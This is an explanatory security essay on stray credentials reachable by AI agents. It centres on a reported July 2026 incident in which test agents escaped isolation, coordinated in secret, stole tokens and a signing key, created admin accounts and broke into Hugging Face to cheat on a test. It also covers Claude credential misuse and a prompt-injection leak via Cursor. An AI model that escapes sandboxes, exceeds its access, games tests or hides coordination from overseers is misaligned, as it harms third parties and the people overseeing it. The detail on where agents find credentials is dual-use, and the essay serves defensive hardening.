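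Several incidents show parts of this route. In 2025, Wiz reported that AI companies had leaked credentials on GitHub, including a token that could give access to private models. The token that Microsoft's researchers published in 2020 gave access to a whole storage account. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a cache, and used it to regain administrator access. None of these is a known theft of a leading company's weights. They show that a small leftover credential can give access to a large store of data, but no one has shown that leftover fragments of weights can do the same.

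The two cases are compatible because stolen access is probably a more important route than leftover weights, and leftover credentials are one way people steal access. A company that wants to protect its weights from leftover data should therefore worry most about the credentials for its weight storage. It can make them expire quickly, restrict them to particular machines and keep them out of logs and dumps. Its next concern should be complete copies that nobody is tracking, such as old checkpoints and full GPU dumps. Scattered fragments in freed memory are a much smaller concern.

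An egress limit is useful against a thief with a valid credential because the thief still has to transfer the weights out. At 1 megabyte per second, the company would have more than eleven days to notice the transfer and revoke the credential. This works only if the credential doesn't also let the thief change the limit, which an administrator's token might do if the limit is a software setting. That is a good reason to follow RAND's advice for SL4 and enforce the limit with hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster.

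## Credentials that agents can reach

Developers give an agent the credentials its task requires, but the agent may come across others. For example, a company might ask an agent to fix a bug and give it a token for one code repository. If an earlier job left a software-publishing token in the same sandbox, the agent can publish software too. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test used credentials they had found to help break into another company's systems.

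### Where agents find credentials

An agent that can run commands can usually read most of the data stored in its environment. The table lists the places where an agent is most likely to find a credential that nobody meant it to use.

| Place | How a credential gets there | Is it leftover data? |
|---|---|---|
| Process environment | A program normally passes its settings, including any keys, to the programs it starts | Usually not, because the keys are still in use |
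| Configuration files | A tool saves a key so that the user doesn't have to log in each time | Only if the user no longer needs the tool |
| Caches | A server keeps copies of files that people or programs have requested or stored | Often |
| Shared storage | Somebody saves a key in a dataset, backup or shared folder | Often |
| Cloud metadata service | The cloud provider issues temporary credentials to a rented machine | No |
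| Traces of earlier runs | An agent leaves behind scripts, command histories or transcripts | Yes |

A cloud metadata service is an address that programs on a rented machine can contact for information about the machine and for temporary credentials, such as those needed to read files from the company's cloud storage. Developers then don't have to store a permanent key on the machine, but unless they restrict access to the service, an agent's code may be able to request the same credentials.

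Agent software often puts keys within the agent's reach. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security research, many agent frameworks tell developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user. The agent can therefore reach login details unrelated to its work.

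Many of these keys last a long time. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without handing over a password. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid.

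### How agents search

People have always stumbled on other people's passwords, but someone who opens a settings file to change one line rarely reads every other file on the machine. An agent can read them all in minutes, and it has a reason to if its task is blocked. The tests that led to the July intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

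Developers also run the same test many times. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a forgotten token, and 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. Copies of one model tend to look in the same places, so the real figure could be lower, but a company that runs thousands of agents can't assume that all of them will miss it.

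If agents can communicate, they can all use a credential that one of them finds. The research organization METR investigated the July incident at OpenAI's offices, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They posted working credentials to the board, so an agent could start with access that another had spent hours looking for.

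An outsider can also get an agent to search for credentials. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which a harmless-looking support ticket led the coding tool Cursor to leak secrets from the user's computer, including cloud credentials. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off human confirmation of the agent's actions.

### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some of their safeguards. The agents escaped their isolated environment through previously unknown flaws in supporting software. They then targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find information that could help them cheat on the test.

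Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to security tests.

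Many of OpenAI's test workloads used the same credential for a server that supplied software packages. Agents used it to leave notes for one another on the server, without exploiting a software flaw. In late June, they used the credential along with a software flaw to gain administrator access. OpenAI discovered this in early July, rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential from new workloads. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to leave notes.

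On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. It checked that they allowed changes to the site, then posted the tokens to the message board. Agents had already used publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, during unrelated work. METR notes that agents also tried to create accounts on the site, but that OpenAI saw no sign they succeeded. Without the tokens, the agents therefore probably could not have uploaded files.

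On 11 July, a flaw in Hugging Face's software let an agent read a worker's environment, which contained production secrets. Agents posted some of these secrets to the message board 26 minutes later, and an agent in a separate test used one to obtain cloud storage credentials. Once agents could run code on the workers, they also collected temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service.

On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate run, using a different unreleased model, found an encrypted copy of the key in a cache. An earlier run had left it there, along with code for making tokens and what the agents needed to decrypt the key. The agents made a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. OpenAI reports that this part of the cache could be read without logging in, and that the activity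 played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The table separates the credentials that were leftover data from those that were in normal use.

| Credential | Was it leftover data? | Did agents need a software flaw to get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared package-server credential | No, OpenAI had given it to the agents | No, but they needed one to become administrators |
| 14 user tokens | Probably, although OpenAI doesn't explain how they got into the dataset | No |
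| Secrets in a worker's environment | No, the worker was using them | Yes |
| Temporary cloud credentials | No, the provider issued them on request | Yes, to run code on the worker |
| Signing-key material in the cache | Yes, from an earlier run | Yes for the original theft, but not to read the copy |

Software flaws caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Without them, agents could have used the 14 tokens to act as the tokens' owners but not to enter the company's production systems. The signing key is the clearest case of harm from leftover data, because the later agents got it without repeating the original theft.

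Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models obtained credentials during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. They used credentials taken from a security company's scanner in one case and read credentials from an exposed debugging page in another. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had previously seen Claude Mythos Preview search for user credentials.

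### What the companies changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The company then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also set stricter rules for what can run on its clusters and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes.

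OpenAI stopped the tests, began rebuilding the compromised cluster and removed the package server from its research environment. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls inside and outside them. It is also adding monitoring, including tripwires. A common tripwire is a fake credential that raises an alarm when someone uses it, which makes searching for stray credentials riskier.

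OpenAI's published plan covers networks and monitoring in much more detail than credentials. It removes the shared credential but doesn't set out new rules for how long tokens should last or how many workloads may share a token. OpenAI may have such rules internally, but other companies can't learn them from the report.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

Limiting a token's lifetime makes old copies useless, as it did for most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the tj-actions attack. By contrast, the tokens that agents obtained for OpenAI's rebuilt package server on 9 July were valid for a year. The agents later tried to use them to gain administrator rights, but failed.

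Limiting a token's scope, meaning what it allows, reduces the harm it can do while it is still valid. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a worker's machine, which let it read information about that machine and the worker, but the system refused when it tried to list other resources or read stored secrets. Another agent had a less restricted token, belonging to a worker's service account, which could read a secret for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 destinations and view a cluster's inventory with administrator-level access.

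Short lifetimes make a company's systems depend on the service that renews tokens. An agent that works for ten hours with one-hour tokens needs nine renewals, and if one fails, the agent may have to stop partway through a task. Narrow scopes require somebody to predict what a task will need, which is difficult when an agent chooses its own steps. If the scope is too narrow, the agent must keep asking a person for more access. Users tend to approve such requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them.

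Agents don't reliably choose the option with the least access. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases. Developers therefore have to enforce limits in the service that accepts the token, where the agent can't change them.

Expiry is a weak defence against a fast attacker. Even if Hugging Face's production secrets had lasted only an hour, they would still have worked when agents posted them 26 minutes after the first disclosure. Expiry also fails if the attacker has the signing key, because the attacker can issue new tokens with new expiry dates. For the same reason, a long-lived credential for renewing tokens needs at least as much protection as the tokens.

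### One identity per workload

A company can give each job its own identity instead of sharing one among many jobs. A service verifies each job's identity and issues a token for that job alone. If something goes wrong, the company can cut off one job without stopping the others, and it can tell from its records which job did what. It can also limit each job to its own files on a shared server.

According to Curity's *AI Agent Access Control*, Anthropic gives Claude its own accounts in services such as Slack and GitHub so that it doesn't use a user's login. An administrator can then end Claude's access everywhere by revoking its identity. Curity, which sells access-control software, considers this only half a solution, because a token should also show who asked the agent to act and what that person allowed.

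Each identity needs an owner, permissions and an end date. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so nobody could have managed their identities by hand. A company has to create identities automatically when a job starts and delete them when the job ends. If deletion fails, unused accounts accumulate and still have access, which is the same problem as a forgotten token.

Giving agents separate identities achieves little if they all have the same permissions. The agents in OpenAI's tests could leave notes on the server with only the basic permission to install packages. Separate logins would have made it easier for OpenAI to identify which agent wrote each note, but the agents could have exchanged messages just as easily if they could all still write to the same shared space.

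The check can also fail if any code on a machine can claim the machine's identity. An agent that breaks out of its own container may then be able to act as any other job on the machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company has also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights, and retired some shared internal services.

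### Credential brokers

A broker is a separate service that uses a credential on an agent's behalf, so that the agent never holds it:

1. The agent asks the broker for an action, such as reading a file from a repository.
2. The broker, which runs outside the sandbox, checks which agent is asking and whether the rules allow the action.
3. The broker adds the credential and sends the request to the repository.
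4. The broker returns the file to the agent without the credential.

An agent that has never had a credential can't post it to a message board, print it in a log or leave it in a cache. An agent also needs a credential to contact the company that provides its model, and a manipulated agent might send that credential to an outsider. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* therefore argues that developers need to hide the credential from the program that is supposed to use it. Anthropic now asks organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep API keys outside the test environment. By default, the environment should have no outside connection except to the model.

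*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker. The agent's code specified a connection by name and completed a call to an outside service without holding a reusable credential. Unrelated destinations didn't receive one either. The evidence is the researchers' own account of one product in one configuration. They say several problems remain, including deciding which actions to allow, removing secrets from outputs and replacing old keys.

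A broker costs money to build and maintain because it needs rules for every service that agents use. It also delays each request, and if it fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Some tools read a key from a file or environment variable, so developers have to rewrite them or find a way for the broker to add the key later.

The broker protects the credential but not necessarily what the credential gives access to. If the broker lets any program in the sandbox delete a repository, an agent can delete it without seeing the token. The broker's responses can also contain other credentials, for example when the agent requests an old settings file that has them in it.

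Collecting credentials in one place also makes that place more valuable to an attacker. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them. A broker would use secrets itself instead of handing them out as that service did, but it still has to store them somewhere. A company therefore needs to keep administrator access to the store away from any machine that runs agents.

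### Blocking metadata access

A company can block sandboxed code from contacting the cloud metadata service. An agent in the sandbox then can't request the machine's credentials, though other programs on the machine still can. The block causes little trouble if the agent only edits files and runs tests. If the agent's tools use the metadata service to get into cloud storage, developers have to supply a separate token or a broker.

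If the block covers the sandbox but not the machine underneath, an agent that escapes the sandbox may be able to make the request from that machine. It may also find another service that can reach the metadata address and will pass on the answer. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their code on the company's own production workers, so blocking only agent sandboxes wouldn't have helped. The company would have had to restrict the workers too, and those workers may have needed the credentials for their normal work.

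The safest approach is therefore to assume that the block on metadata access will sometimes fail, and to give the machine's credentials very few permissions. Narrow permissions limited the agent whose wider requests Hugging Face's system refused. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI lists blocking metadata access among its changes, although OpenAI is more broadly limiting indirect paths out of its research environment through cloud infrastructure.

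### A fresh environment for each run

Deleting the sandbox after each run removes the scripts, temporary files, command histories and transcripts that the next agent might read. This works even for secrets nobody knows about, because the company doesn't have to recognize a credential to delete it.

Each new environment takes time to start and load its software. If this takes 30 seconds, setting up 10,000 runs takes about 83 hours of machine time. Companies use shared caches and prepared snapshots to reduce setup time, but both can carry credentials from one run to another.

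Deleting the environment also destroys evidence of what the agent did, so a company that wants to investigate later must first copy the records, and any credentials in them, to a better-protected place.

OpenAI already gave each run its own container. The signing key reached a later run anyway, because earlier agents had left it on a package server that kept running after their containers were gone. To prevent this, a company has to list every service that agents can write to, then either clear it between runs, give each run its own area on it, or make it read-only. A read-only package cache would still have supplied packages, but agents couldn't have stored keys on it.

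### Cleaning up after a break-in

After a break-in, a company has to assume that the intruder copied every credential within reach. Replacing those credentials, known as rotation, makes the copies useless. Keys that sign tokens should be replaced first, because an intruder who has one can keep making new tokens while staff revoke the old ones.

Rotation also has to cover credentials copied outside the company's systems. The agents had stored credentials on the message board, in public Hugging Face datasets and in an account at another company that OpenAI doesn't name. They got into that account with a password or token from a public archive of pasted text. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the account and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them, so the copies of those two no longer worked.

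Replacing a credential can interrupt every program that uses it. A company that replaces a signing key normally has to reject every token the old key signed, including those of legitimate users. It may also discover that an old program has the credential written into its code and that nobody remembers how to change it. Companies are therefore tempted to replace only the credentials they know an intruder used. But the intruder may have stolen others and saved them for later, which is a good reason for the wider, precautionary rotation that Hugging Face began.

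The search for remnants should cover copies of secrets and any files, accounts and programs that the intruder left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A search for the text of the signing key would probably have missed the copy in the cache because that copy was encrypted. Replacing the key would have made the copy harmless even if nobody found it.

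OpenAI hadn't replaced the signing key by 19 July because it hadn't yet detected the theft. An alert that day led to the investigation that uncovered the theft. Replacing important keys on a schedule makes clean-up less dependent on detection. If OpenAI had changed the signing key every day, the later run couldn't have used the six-day-old copy, even though nobody knew about the theft.

An investigation also creates new copies of credentials, because the attacker's logs contain many of them. After commercial AI services refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model on its own machines. The company notes that this also kept the credentials in those records from leaving its environment.

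### An old principle with less room for error

A security engineer could reasonably say that none of this is new. The principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access it needs for its job, is decades old. Expiring tokens, separate accounts and key rotation also existed long before AI agents. OpenAI largely agrees, reporting that groups of agents don't change the rules of security intrusions and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

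Companies can't get away with breaking these rules for as long as they used to. A forgotten token in an obscure dataset may have been safe for years because nobody had the patience to look for it. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. A company that reviews its permissions once a year could easily be harmed before its next review.

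Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents. An administrator can list what a backup program needs, because it does the same thing every night. An agent told to "fix the failing tests" might need to read one file or change five services. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes guaranteed least privilege for agents as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, companies will probably give agents more access than they use, so removing stray credentials they can reach becomes more important.

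The July incident may make everyday agents seem more dangerous than they are. OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software, removed some of their safeguards and given some of them tasks that were probably impossible. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran them with the software and instructions from its products. A company whose agents only edit documents faces a much lower risk, although an outsider could still manipulate those agents or send their own.

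Defenders can also use agents to search for credentials. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that AI makes forgotten permissions easier to exploit but also easier to find and fix. A company can run an agent in a copy of its sandbox and tell it to report any credentials it finds. The company can then remove them before real work begins. The search needs close supervision because the agent will collect the secrets that the company wants to protect. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the sandbox is free of credentials, since another run may look somewhere else.
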